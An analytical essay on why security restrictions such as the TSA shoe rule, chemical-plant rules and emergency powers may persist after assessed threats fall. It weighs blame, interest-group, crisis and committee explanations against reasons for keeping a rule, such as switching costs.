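# Why security restrictions persist after threat assessments decline

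## The ratchet claim and how it can be tested

Security restrictions are rules that governments adopt to make deliberate attacks harder. For example, air travellers in the United States had to take off their shoes at checkpoints from 2006 until July 2025 (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025). A federal program also required high-risk chemical plants to follow approved security plans until it expired in July 2023, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

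Writers on emergency powers often compare security policy to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. On this view, rules tighten after a scare and don't loosen when the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. Malmö University's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025), whose title uses the French word for ratchet, applies the idea to Europe and concludes that governments rarely reverse antiterrorism laws even when the threat changes.

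### What counts as a ratchet

A ratchet is a pattern in which rules tighten when the assessed threat rises but loosen much less, or not at all, when it falls. Suppose officials tighten the rules by an amount *a* each time the assessed threat goes up a step, and loosen them by *b* each time it comes down a step. There is a ratchet if *b* is zero or well below *a*. When the assessed threat rises one step and then falls back, the rules end up stricter than before by *a* − *b*.

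Authors disagree about how strong the pattern is. A commentator in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, described a ratchet of constant demands for more agency authority, even after a review commission had found the FBI's reforms disappointing. This claim covers growth under all conditions and does not depend on a falling threat. The economist Robert Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, made a milder claim. He divided a crisis into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. In his account, government does shrink during retrenchment, but by less than it grew. Higgs measured the shortfall against two baselines: the size of government before the crisis and the size it would have reached at its earlier pace of growth. The second comparison is more demanding, since anything already growing will be larger after a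 crisis whether or not the crisis had any effect.

Lawyers usually put the claim in terms of constitutional rights. In their 2003 article *Accommodating emergencies*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule summarised this version in order to criticise it. It holds that each emergency reduces constitutional protections, the country only partly restores them afterwards, and the executive ends up with more power than it had before. Posner and Vermeule objected that its supporters had named no mechanism that lets executive power rise but stops it from falling. They also thought that long-term technological and demographic change explained the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies did.

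Much of the argument conflates observations that need separate evidence. A rule may simply stay in force, as most laws do, which is not in itself evidence about the threat. A rule may also stay after the assessed threat has fallen, which is the pattern defined above. Why it stays is a further question. The officials who could end the rule may be biased, caring more about their own exposure to blame than about the burden on everyone else. Or they may have a good reason to keep it, for example that it imposes little burden and still stops attacks that would otherwise resume.

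These answers are easily mixed together, as they are in Austen Givens's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013). Givens, then a doctoral student, proposed five reasons that antiterrorism laws persist, all under the heading of the ratchet effect: the laws work, they also help against groups other than the one that prompted them, repeal is hard in any democracy, politicians fear an attack just after a repeal, and agencies stand to lose money and staff. But a law that people keep because it works is an ordinary success, which needs no special theory to explain it.

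Vermeule (2008) supplied a benchmark that helps separate the two kinds of cause. He imagined a rational legislature that revises its view of the risk as the evidence warrants and gives the executive new power accordingly. Executives usually gain authority in emergencies, so he asked whether they gain more than such a legislature would grant. The same benchmark applies when the emergency subsides, where the question is whether a legislature that had learned of the lower threat and counted the costs honestly would still keep the rule.

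Returning to the earlier rules would sometimes be a mistake, because a crisis can teach something that remains true after the alarm has passed. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) gives the example of airline security before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was based on the assumptions that hijackers would not accept their own deaths and could not fly the aircraft. Both assumptions were wrong, and a return to the procedures of 2000 would repeat the mistake, however few hijackers remained. The paper was a reply to *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, in which Tushnet (2004), another law professor, had also argued that an emergency can loosen political constraints and let officials enact what they already wanted. Higgs thought the USA PATRIOT Act, the main American antiterrorism law of 2001, was mostly a collection of provisions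 that the Justice Department had long sought. If so, its survival under a lower threat is not very surprising, since the attacks were more an opportunity to pass those provisions than the reason for them.

### Restrictions, powers and programs

Security policy includes at least three kinds of measure, and evidence about one may not carry over to another.

A restriction on private conduct tells people or firms what they must do or may not do, as the shoe rule did. They bear the burden directly and have a motive to complain. A power of the state, such as the authority to collect telephone records or to declare an emergency, lets officials act where they otherwise could not. The people it affects may never learn that officials have used it, and the officials who hold it may be able to block its removal. Under the American emergency statute of the 1970s, Congress could at first end a presidential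 emergency by a majority vote. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, and in 1985 Congress changed the procedure to a joint resolution, which the president can veto, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains. That obstacle exists regardless of how serious anyone thinks the threat is. A spending program consists of staff, equipment and contracts, and budget cuts can shrink it without any change to the law behind it.

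Real measures often combine these. The chemical program imposed legal obligations on plants and employed federal staff. The obligations stopped at once in 2023, but the agency still had 214 people working on chemical security in fiscal year 2024. Counting only staff would therefore have dated the program's end later than counting legal obligations.

The distinction matters most for broad measures of government growth. Higgs's index combines the "size, scope, and power" of government in a single line, which can go up because spending rose, even in years when officials relaxed the rules on private conduct. A study that finds permanently higher spending after wars is evidence about budgets, and applying that finding to a search rule or a laboratory permit requires a further argument.

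### Why a falling threat is hard to see

A threat assessment is a judgement of how likely a deliberate attack is and how harmful it would be. Intelligence agencies, scientific panels and the government departments that run security programs make these judgements, as do companies that examine how someone might misuse their products.

The likelihood of an attack and the harm it would cause can change separately, and many public assessments mostly measure harm. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, cites a US Department of Homeland Security estimate that attackers who turned high-risk chemicals into a weapon could cause anything from deaths inside one plant to damage on the scale of a nuclear explosion. It also cites the department's estimate that more than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of a high-risk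 chemical facility in 2025. Neither estimate would change if every terrorist group lost interest in chemicals. An assessment based on the worst case can therefore hardly fall, even when an attack becomes less likely.

Likelihood is harder to track, partly because of secrecy. According to Posner and Vermeule, judges defer to the executive in emergencies partly because they believe it knows more about the threat than they do. Outside researchers usually know less than judges.

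The most serious attacks are also rare, so the record contains little information. Suppose that attacks of some type arrive at random, on average once in ten years, and that the true rate then drops by half. The chance of five years without an attack rises from about 61 percent to about 78 percent. Five quiet years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and it would take about 46 quiet years for that ratio to reach ten. Even a long quiet period might not mean that the threat had declined, because the rule itself may have prevented attacks. Givens noted that Max Boot, of the Council on Foreign Relations, credited surveillance by the National Security Agency with helping to reduce terrorist incidents in the United States after 2001, a claim that incident counts alone cannot settle.

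The wording of assessments adds to the difficulty. The statement that an attack "cannot be ruled out" is true at any probability above zero, so an official can write it whether the threat has fallen by nine tenths or doubled.

Wars mostly end with a surrender or a treaty, but a terrorist threat fades unevenly, new groups appear, and usually no one declares the danger over. In 2013 Givens wrote in one sentence that al-Qaeda had weakened significantly since 2001 and that terrorism remained a significant threat to the United States, with that April's Boston Marathon bombing as his example. A researcher using that passage to classify the Patriot Act could record a fall in the threat or no fall, depending on whether "the threat" meant al-Qaeda or terrorism in general.

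Public opinion is a poor substitute for an official threat assessment. According to a summary on HSToday, a homeland security news site, a paper by John Mueller and Mark Stewart found that Americans' worry about terrorism jumps after an attack and subsides within months, but that its general level has not changed notably since 2001. Legislators who waited for voters to feel safe before easing restrictions would therefore not have eased any in that time.

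The agency that runs a rule often helps to write the assessment that justifies it. If that agency is slow to acknowledge that the threat has declined, the assessment never shows a decline, and the case does not look like a ratchet even though the assessment itself is subject to one. This problem has no clean solution, but judgements by outside bodies, where they exist, deserve extra weight.

### Proposed mechanisms

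Four explanations for the pattern recur in the literature:

- Under blame asymmetry, an official gets more blame for an attack that follows a loosened rule than for one under an unchanged rule, and little credit for removing a useless one.
- A compliance industry of firms, consultants and staff earns its living from a rule, and together with the agency that enforces the rule it has reason to defend it.
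- Institutional biosafety committees, which must approve certain work with engineered genetic material or dangerous organisms at their institutions, may go on demanding precautions that the evidence no longer supports.
- Governments gain powers in a crisis and hand back only some of them afterwards.

The ratchet claim about crisis powers describes a pattern more than it explains it, as Posner and Vermeule complained. Higgs tried to explain the pattern. In his account, opportunists inside and outside government use a crisis to create agencies, laws and court precedents, some of which outlast it. The crisis also changes what the public thinks government should do.

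People now apply the same reasoning to AI-bio rules, which are laws, government policies and company safeguards meant to stop AI from helping anyone cause biological harm, including by screening synthetic DNA orders. Some critics expect these rules to stay even if the danger proves smaller than their designers feared. This is a forecast of what officials and companies would do if the assessed threat fell, and it does not imply that the threat has fallen. For now, the evidence has to come from older rules.

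### The test

A case supports the ratchet claim only if the assessed threat fell, loosening was possible, and the rule stayed.

The threat counts as having fallen only if somebody with relevant knowledge judged it lower than the level that justified the rule. The level before the crisis is the wrong comparison if the crisis exposed an earlier mistake. Loosening was possible if some person or body had the legal authority to relax the rule and an occasion to consider doing so. It may still have been politically difficult, which is part of what the proposed mechanisms are meant to explain. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, automatically creates an occasion for review. A rule can also stay partly in place. Travellers who paid for PreCheck could keep their shoes on from 2013, twelve years before everyone else, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal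 rule gets the boot* (2025).

Neither opening case passes the test as it stands. When Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the shoe rule, she credited better technology and several layers of screening, and TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) mentioned shorter waits and hospitality. A lower threat was not the stated reason, and the rule's long life counts as a ratchet only if evidence shows that the assessed threat fell while the rule was in force. The chemical program ended while the agency responsible for it still saw serious risks, so it is good evidence that security rules can end but not of how officials respond to a falling threat.

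A case that passes the test shows the ratchet pattern but not its cause. The same history can result from bias or from good reasons, so each case also requires asking, as Vermeule does, what a rational legislature would have done.

Choosing unrepresentative cases can mislead as much as misreading them. Travellers notice the rules that still delay them and forget the ones that disappeared, and scholars who study the persistence of antiterrorism law tend to begin with a law that persisted. If a government adopts 100 emergency rules and 80 are gone ten years later, someone who searches the statute book will find only the 20 survivors and may conclude that such rules never end. Posner and Vermeule made a related objection to the constitutional version of the claim, that its supporters point to the growth of executive power and leave out the growth of individual rights. Selection can also make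 rules seem less persistent than they are, because a dramatic repeal attracts more attention than a quiet renewal. A fair count starts with all the rules adopted at a given time and tracks whether and when each one ended. Such lists are rare for security restrictions and more common for agencies and spending programs.

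## Theory: political incentives that could keep a rule in place

Each of the four mechanisms rests on premises that can be true of one rule and false of another.

### Blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the standard account of blame in politics, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

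In addition to the blame asymmetry, the argument requires that voters can tell which official loosened a security rule and that the official cares more about blame than about the burden the rule puts on everyone else. Under these conditions, an official may keep a rule that he or she privately thinks is useless. Givens argues in the Harvard National Security Journal that a politician known as the one who "turned off the alarm system" has no political future, even if the repeal did nothing to cause the attack that followed.

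An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a rule stops no attacks, and an official who drops it gains 1 unit of credit. The official loses 100 units if an attack happens while the rule stands and 1,000 if one happens after the rule is dropped. Let *p* be the probability of an attack in the coming year, which is the same in both cases because the rule is useless. The official's expected loss is 100*p* from keeping the rule and 1,000*p* − 1 from dropping it. The official therefore drops the rule only if 900*p* is less than 1, which means an annual probability below about 0.11 percent.

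If the assessed threat falls from 2 percent a year to 0.2 percent, dropping the rule leaves the official 0.8 units worse off, compared with 17 units before. The official still keeps the rule, so an outsider sees no change.

In general, the official drops the rule when the probability of an attack is below *c* / (*L* − *K*), where *c* is the credit for dropping the rule, *L* is the blame for an attack after loosening and *K* is the blame for an attack under the unchanged rule. Blame affects the decision only through the gap between *L* and *K*. If voters assigned 1,000 units of blame for every attack, whatever the official had done, the official would drop a useless rule at any threat level.

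New technology can narrow the gap by giving the official an excuse, because a better scanner has replaced the old check. If the excuse cuts the blame after loosening from 1,000 to 300, the threshold rises to 0.5 percent and the official drops the rule. At the old threat level of 2 percent, the official would still have lost 3 units by dropping it, even with the excuse. In this example the rule ends only because the threat fell and an excuse became available, but the official has reason to mention only the excuse. Stated reasons, such as the better technology that Noem cited for ending the shoe rule, are therefore weak evidence about whether a lower threat played a part.

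The example so far explains why a rule is too strict, but not why it is stricter than before the scare. Suppose the annual probability of an attack was already 0.2 percent before the scare and there was no rule. Nobody blamed officials for lacking a rule that nobody had proposed. Then an attack occurred, someone proposed the rule, and refusing it became a visible choice. The rule remained after the probability returned to 0.2 percent. This explanation holds only if voters judge officials by what they change. If voters had been just as ready to blame officials for never adopting the rule, officials would have adopted it before the scare.

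Several formal models include electoral motives. Dragu, in *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention*, writes that officials "insure themselves" against the electoral cost of the next attack by not opposing harsh measures during a crisis. He was writing about adopting such measures, but an official who later votes to repeal them gives up the same insurance. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's model distinguishes counterterrorism measures that voters can observe, each aimed at one type of attack, from general measures that they cannot observe. In the model, electoral pressure pushes spending toward the visible measures and away from the mix that would give the most security. If the model is right, a checkpoint should be harder to give up than an equally valuable intelligence program that voters cannot see.

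Dragu and Polborn, in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, showed that officials can have an incentive to keep measures that do harm. In their model, an elected executive chooses a level of repression, and members of a community can help by reporting plots and discouraging extremists. Repression directly lowers the probability of an attack, but it also makes the community care less about preventing one. Because counterterrorism is secret, the two sides choose at the same time, and the executive takes the community's help as given. A bigger electoral reward for preventing attacks then leads to more repression, and security can fall. With a known legal limit on repression, the same electoral pressure increases security. Without such a limit, the executive gains little from holding back, since the community cannot see the restraint and respond to it.

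The political risk of loosening a security rule may also depend on the official's party. *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* presents a model in which left-wing incumbents respond to terrorist threats more aggressively than right-wing ones to convince voters that they can be trusted. In the model, an attack damages the reputation of a left-wing incumbent and improves that of a right-wing one. If this is right, parties with a hawkish reputation can relax security rules with less political risk. A Republican official ended the shoe rule, which is consistent with this, but a single case is weak evidence.

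Weaver lists ways officials avoid blame when they don't want to decide. They keep the issue off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or join a position once it has become popular. Keeping the issue off the agenda preserves a rule, since a rule that nobody reviews stays in force. Passing the decision to an outside panel can have the opposite effect, because the panel may recommend loosening the rule and take the blame.

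Unlike the other mechanisms, blame can preserve a rule that makes no money for anyone. It also implies that small changes in who appears responsible can decide whether a rule survives. Both claims depend on whether people assign blame in this lopsided way, which experiments can test.

### Stakes

The second mechanism begins with the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little. In the large group, each person gains from the group's success whether or not they contributed, so most people leave the work to others.

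Suppose a security rule costs 300 million people one dollar each per year and brings ten firms $10 million each. The public loses three times as much as the firms gain. But nobody will spend an afternoon lobbying to save a dollar, while each firm can afford a full-time lobbyist. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), applied similar reasoning to regulated industries and concluded that regulation generally serves the industry, which obtains it from politicians in exchange for votes and money.

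Firms that profit from a rule seldom give that as a public reason to keep it, but they can rely on other groups' moral arguments. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using bans on Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell liquor while the legal shops were closed. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons while doing what the bootleggers wanted. In a security version, victims' families or safety campaigners might make the moral case for a restriction, and the makers of detection equipment would profit from it.

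A falling threat weakens the moral case for the rule, but the equipment makers in such a coalition earn as much as before until somebody ends the rule. The coalition should therefore survive a lower threat as long as some respected group still vouches for the rule, and it should be at risk of collapse once only the equipment makers are left.

Agencies can also have a stake in keeping a rule. According to a 2025 post on the legal blog Balkinization, an agency, once created, "develops a constituency and logic of continuation." The post uses this to explain why much of the American state built under Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson survived Ronald Reagan's attempt to dismantle it. Staff want to keep their jobs, managers want to keep their budgets, and the people an agency serves want the service. Nobody has to be dishonest about the threat for this to happen, because people who have spent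 ten years working on a danger tend to think it is serious.

In Dragu's model, a security agency gains from restrictions even if its budget never changes. The agency is worse off when an attack is more likely and when it puts more effort into prevention. A restriction on speech makes terrorist activity harder, so the terrorist group does less of it, and the agency can reduce its own effort and still end up better off. If the agency expects an attack to bring new restrictions, it puts less effort into preventing the first attack, because easier working conditions later would make up for part of its loss. The model does not explain persistence by itself, because it has only two periods and assumes that a restriction adopted after the first lasts through the second. It shows why an agency would defend a restriction, but not why a legislature would agree to keep it.

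A rule that firms lobbied for is not necessarily wasteful. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2022), in *Politically influenced counterterrorism policy and welfare efficiency*, modelled two countries that face the same terrorists while defence firms lobby for more counterterrorism. When one country attacks the terrorists directly, the other also benefits, so each is tempted to do too little. In their model, lobbying in one country reduces both this shortfall and terrorism.

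Stigler's reasoning can also predict that rules will loosen, because the costs of a security rule are often concentrated too. Airlines and chemical manufacturers are few, rich and well organised, and they pay for many of the rules that apply to them. Every firm has reason to oppose a rule before it takes effect, but firms that have since bought the equipment and trained the staff may prefer to keep it, because a new competitor would have to pay the same costs to enter the market.

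The stakes mechanism, unlike the blame mechanism, implies that resistance to ending a rule grows with the money and jobs that depend on it. A rule that creates no jobs or equipment sales should be easy to drop, while one that supports a large industry should survive even when officials have a good excuse for ending it.

### Crisis

Robert Higgs set out the third argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government in the twentieth century. His five phases describe the path of government through a crisis. The causal argument behind them runs roughly as follows:

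1. A war or depression makes the public demand that government act, and opposition to new powers weakens.
2. Officials rely heavily on commands such as conscription, price controls and rationing. These hide the cost of the policy better than taxes would, so people resist less.
3. When the crisis ends, government gives up many of these measures but not all of them. The remainder survives in statutes, agency decisions and court rulings.
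4. People who have lived under the larger government come to think of it as normal, or as proof that government can solve such problems.
5. The next crisis begins with more powers already in law, more precedents to cite and a public that objects less.

The fourth step concerns ideology, which distinguishes Higgs from writers who explain persistence by interests alone. In *Government Growth*, he points to Americans who still opposed big government in 1930 but were won over by fifteen years of depression and war. One result was the Employment Act of 1946, which committed the federal government to managing the economy in peacetime. Some wartime measures also survived, including New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

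Emergency economic powers show how a legal precedent set in one crisis can be used in another. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close the banks, although the country was at peace. In 1977 Congress restricted the act to wartime and passed a separate law for peacetime emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 2025 President Trump used that law to impose tariffs on most US trading partners.

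The tariff case also drew attention to how the veto protects the underlying powers as well as declared emergencies. *Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich, 2026) describes how Justice Neil Gorsuch spoke of a "retrieval problem" at the Supreme Court's hearing in November 2025. Congress can give the president a power by a bare majority, since the president will gladly sign the bill, but it will probably need two thirds of both houses to take the power back, since most presidents would veto the attempt. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House instead of 218. The gap in the Senate is smaller in practice than the theory suggests, because most bills already need 60 votes to end debate, and an override needs 67.

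The obstacle protects only some measures. Diedrich notes that it is greatest for powers given to the president, or to officials whom the president can dismiss, and absent for powers given to courts, which have no veto. It also does not stop a president from giving up the use of a power. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but his veto stood. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and the Supreme Court cancelled its hearing in a case about the wall (Weitzman 2021, *Back to Good*), but the statutes that had allowed the declaration remained.

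Figures that Higgs cites both support and complicate his argument. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of GDP in Britain, which fought in the First World War, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent in Sweden, which did not. By 1980, however, spending had reached 60.1 percent in Sweden, which also stayed out of the Second World War, compared with 43.0 percent in Britain. Higgs accepts that government can grow very large without a war, and he lists industrialisation, the growth of cities and wider voting rights as further causes. Statistical tests are needed to separate their effects from those of crises.

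*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025) introduces four papers that extend the argument. One, by Yonk and Alec Stamm, treats the United States and China as each other's crisis. In their account, when one government expands its powers, the other sees a threat and expands its own, which leaves little time for either to retreat. Another, by Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, describes how a series of overlapping crises built up the American nuclear arsenal. It must also explain why the drawdown of nuclear arsenals began in the mid-1960s. Ideology is central to Coyne and Hall's framework, as it is to Higgs's, which makes the theory more flexible but also harder to refute. If changes in ideology can account for both growth and retreat, a researcher needs to measure ideology before the outcome is known.

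The crisis mechanism makes two predictions that don't follow from the blame or stakes mechanisms. The first is that a measure adopted in an emergency will outlast a similar one adopted in a calm year, even if both have the same cost, industry backing and officials in charge. The second is that public attitudes will change after the crisis and stay changed.

### Committees

The fourth mechanism concerns research institutions rather than national politics. An American institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health for work with engineered genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee sets the precautions for the experiments it approves.

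Four premises imply that a committee reviewing experiments will tend to ask for more precautions than the evidence requires, even if every member is competent and well-meaning. First, if an approved experiment injures someone or releases an organism, investigators will ask why the committee approved it. Second, if the committee delays or discourages an experiment that would have led to a useful discovery, no one can identify the loss, because the discovery never happened. Third, the researchers, not the committee, spend the time and money that extra precautions require. Fourth, the institution fears losing its funding more than it values any single project.

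In the formula for blame, this is the case where *c*, the credit for loosening, is close to zero. The threshold is then also close to zero, so the committee keeps a precaution at almost any level of risk. A politician's good deed is real but poorly rewarded, whereas here nobody can observe the benefit.

The last two premises are the easiest to doubt. Most committee members are scientists at the same institution, and many have experiments of their own that need approval. They know the problems delays cause, and they hear complaints from colleagues. A university known for slow reviews may also lose researchers to others. These pressures give the committee some reason to loosen the restrictions, though probably more at some institutions than others.

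That variation helps set this mechanism apart. A national rule can change in a day, but hundreds of committees must then decide separately what to do about their local requirements. If the mechanism is right, many will keep precautions that the national rule no longer requires, and the institutions that depend most on outside funding will keep the most. The other three mechanisms mostly concern the national rule and do not predict this delay.

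### Ratchets as a matter of logic

The economist Robin Hanson's version of the ratchet doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He noted that people occasionally cause disasters in any activity. If a society tightens its rules after each disaster but never loosens them after a long quiet period, the rules can only get stricter. Hanson argued that anyone who accepts both habits might as well adopt the much stricter rules today, since the rules will eventually get that strict. *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, quotes this argument in order to dispute it.

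The argument is valid. People who think, as many do, that a disaster is a reason for stricter rules must accept that the absence of disasters is a reason for looser ones, because if a disaster would raise the estimated risk, its absence must lower it.

But an attack can raise a regulator's estimate of the threat far more than a year without one lowers it. Suppose a regulator thinks the annual probability of an attack is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.2 percent, for an average estimate of 1.1 percent. An attack in the first year would raise the estimate to about 1.84 percent, while a quiet year would lower it to about 1.09 percent. It would take about 88 consecutive quiet years to bring the estimate down to 0.5 percent. A reasonable regulator who learned only from attacks and their absence would therefore tighten visibly after a disaster and then appear to do nothing for decades. An apparent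 case of Hanson's ratchet may thus be slow learning from rare events. Better information, such as intelligence that a terrorist group has broken up, should lead to faster loosening, so a case in which officials ignored such information is stronger evidence of a ratchet than one in which time simply passed.

The Incidental Economist replied that Hanson's argument is logically sound but does not describe what actually happens. The post notes that special interests work to weaken regulations, as they have in finance in recent decades, and that some administrations enforce rules less strictly than others. Technology also changes, so a fixed rule gradually stops applying to what people do. The reply is short and consists mostly of rhetorical questions, but it refutes the claim that rules never loosen. It is a weaker objection to a claim about security rules in particular, because airport passengers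 lack the wealth and organisation that banks can use to oppose regulation.

Enforcement affects how researchers should measure the loosening of restrictions. If inspectors stop checking compliance with a rule, it stays on the books but its burden is gone. Someone who reads only the statute would count this as persistence.

### The objection that nothing works in one direction only

Posner and Vermeule's complaint that nobody has identified a one-way mechanism is the most serious challenge to these theories. A mechanical ratchet has a force that turns the wheel and a catch that stops it from turning back. Writers on emergency powers usually describe the force, which may be fear, opportunism or deference to the executive, but not the catch. If public fear lets an executive gain power, calm should let the legislature take it back. If some interest groups can get a law passed, others should be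 able to get it repealed. An explanation that works equally well in both directions predicts that restrictions will tighten and loosen with the threat.

Their second objection was that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of the people who consent to new powers. If it is well known that emergency powers outlast emergencies, legislators and voters would consider the later harm before granting a power, and would grant less of it or attach an expiry date. The ratchet can continue only if people fail, in each emergency, to expect a repeat of what happened after the last one.

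They also rejected the opposite, optimistic theory that repeated emergencies produce a ratchet in favour of liberty. They doubted that emergencies push constitutional law steadily in any direction, so their objection is more than a defence of executive power.

Finally, Posner and Vermeule asked why a ratchet would be bad. Their 2004 reply to Tushnet lists changes they trace to emergencies, including Social Security, the vote for women and the end of slavery. Few people would want these undone because the emergency had passed. Security rules can also be worth keeping after an emergency, and keeping one for a time can be wise because it would be expensive to rebuild if the threat returned.

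That reply also helps answer their first complaint, because in it they describe the status quo before an emergency as entrenched. Entrenchment makes policy hard to loosen as well as to tighten. But an attack is sudden and gets everyone's attention, whereas a threat usually declines slowly, with no event to mark it. If only a shock can overcome entrenchment, and most shocks favor tightening, the result is a ratchet, even if everyone involved is merely busy rather than irrational.

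It is uncertain whether shocks mostly push toward tighter restrictions, because scandals can push the other way. After a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, Congress passed a 1978 law requiring court orders for much of the surveillance that the executive had previously carried out on its own authority. A ratchet of this type exists only where attacks and scares outnumber or outweigh scandals.

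The blame mechanism meets the objection only if voters compare officials with the existing policy. Officials then face extra blame for changing a rule, which keeps it in place. Without that extra blame, the mechanism explains why rules are strict but not why they are stricter after a scare than before. Weaver's later paper, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), complicates the argument because it holds that politics dominated by negative messages tends to produce stalemate. Stalemate prevents tightening as well as loosening, so blame produces a ratchet only if an attack suspends the stalemate and a quiet decade does not.

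The stakes mechanism best explains why a rule could stay in place, because a rule can create groups that benefit from keeping it. A new rule creates work for inspectors, consultants and firms that sell the required equipment. These groups did not need to exist for the rule to pass, but once they do, they add to the opposition to loosening it. This effect is absent where a rule creates little business, and organised opponents may overcome it where the rule is expensive for a few large firms.

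Higgs's argument is the most exposed to the objection, since his phases describe the pattern that needs explaining. Its legal part meets the objection well for powers that the executive holds, because a president's veto makes it harder for the legislature to take a power back but not to grant it. The ideological part is weaker. People may get used to a restriction and stop minding it, which the literature calls adaptive preferences, but they may also get tired of it, and the theory doesn't determine which will happen. A legislator who foresees that a power will last may still grant it, because the later burdens will fall on other people after the next election.

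The committee mechanism explains why a committee demands too much at any given time, but not why its demands grow. For requirements to ratchet up, committees must add precautions after accidents or new national guidance, then keep them when the guidance relaxes. They keep them because the research lost as a result is invisible, but they add them only under outside pressure, from an accident or a nervous funding agency.

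Each of the four can therefore keep a rule in place only under particular conditions. Those conditions lead to the following predictions for cases where the assessed threat has fallen.

| Mechanism | Who resists loosening | What makes loosening possible | What would count against the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Officials whom voters would identify with the change | An excuse such as new technology, an outside panel that shares responsibility, or a threat so low that blame is unlikely | Voters blame officials equally for attacks under kept and loosened rules, or exposed officials loosen as readily as protected ones |
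| Stakes | Firms, consultants and agency staff who earn their living from the rule | Well-organised opponents who pay for the rule, other work for the staff and firms, or the loss of the rule's respected supporters | Rules with a large industry behind them end as often as similar rules with none |
| Crisis | Holders of the new powers, and a public that has come to accept them | An expiry date, a president willing to sign the repeal, or a scandal | Government returns to its earlier path after crises, or measures adopted in calm years last just as long |
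| Committees | Committee members and institutions that answer for accidents | National exemptions that remove the need for review, or managers who hold committees responsible for delay | Committees drop their local precautions soon after the national rule does |

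## Theory: when keeping the rule is the right decision

A rational legislature of the kind Vermeule imagined, with no fear of blame and no industry to please, might still keep a security rule after the assessed threat had fallen. The threat may be low because the rule works. Restoring the rule later may cost more than repeal would save in the meantime. If repeal could lead to irreversible harm, it may be worth waiting for better information.

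### The threat with and without the rule

Suppose the annual risk of an attack is 0.2 percent while a rule is in force and would be 1.2 percent without it. An analyst who sees only the first figure will call the threat low and may conclude that the rule is unnecessary, but repeal would make an attack six times as likely. If an attack would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the rule prevents an expected loss of 10 units a year. Suppose the risk is also 0.2 percent under a second rule, but would rise to only 0.25 percent if that rule were repealed. The second rule prevents an expected loss of half a unit a year. The assessed threat is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to decide which rule to keep.

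This mistake is common in disaster planning, where it is called the preparedness paradox. A society prepares well, suffers little damage and decides it never needed to prepare.

A change in the assessed threat is more informative than its level. If the first rule stops five out of six attacks and the risk without it halves, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, then the risk with the rule also halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, and the rule's benefit drops from 10 units a year to 5. A fall in the assessed threat under an unchanged rule is therefore a reason to reconsider the rule, unless the rule has become more effective. A fall that began when the rule took effect may not be a reason to reconsider it, because the rule may have caused the fall. A case should count as a ratchet only if the threat that would exist without the rule has fallen.

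Nobody can directly observe the threat that would exist without the rule, so defenders of a useless rule can credit it for every quiet year. Researchers can get some indirect evidence by comparing places or periods with and without the rule, running covert tests of whether it stops anyone, and studying what captured plotters had planned. These methods have flaws. For example, if searches at one target drive attackers to another, comparing the two targets will overstate the rule's benefit.

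### Switching costs

Even with a good estimate of the rule's effect, policymakers must also consider the cost of ending the rule and bringing it back. This cost creates hysteresis, which means that the threat must fall below the level that justified adopting the rule before removing it is worthwhile.

If a rule costs 10 units a year and an attack costs 1,000, the rule breaks even when it cuts the annual risk of an attack by 1 percentage point. If officials could remove and restore the rule at no cost, they should keep it only as long as it cuts the risk by at least that much.

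Now suppose that rebuilding the rule would cost 30 units, for new staff, equipment and legislation. The threat is low today but has a 10 percent chance of returning each year, so it will stay low for ten years on average. For simplicity, later costs count as much as costs today. If the rule currently cuts the annual risk by *r* percentage points, it prevents a loss of 10*r* units a year, so repeal saves a net 10 − 10*r* units a year. Over ten years, repeal saves 10 × (10 − 10*r*) units, but the government must then pay 30 units to rebuild the rule. Repeal is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than 3 units a year, which requires *r* to be below 0.7.

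The threshold for adopting a rule is higher than the threshold for keeping one. If building the rule the first time also costs 30, and the danger that prompts it will last ten years on average, the rule must save at least 3 units a year more than it costs to run, which means cutting the risk by more than 1.3 points. Between 0.7 and 1.3 points, the right decision depends on whether the rule already exists, so if two countries face the same threat and only one has the rule, neither would gain by copying the other.

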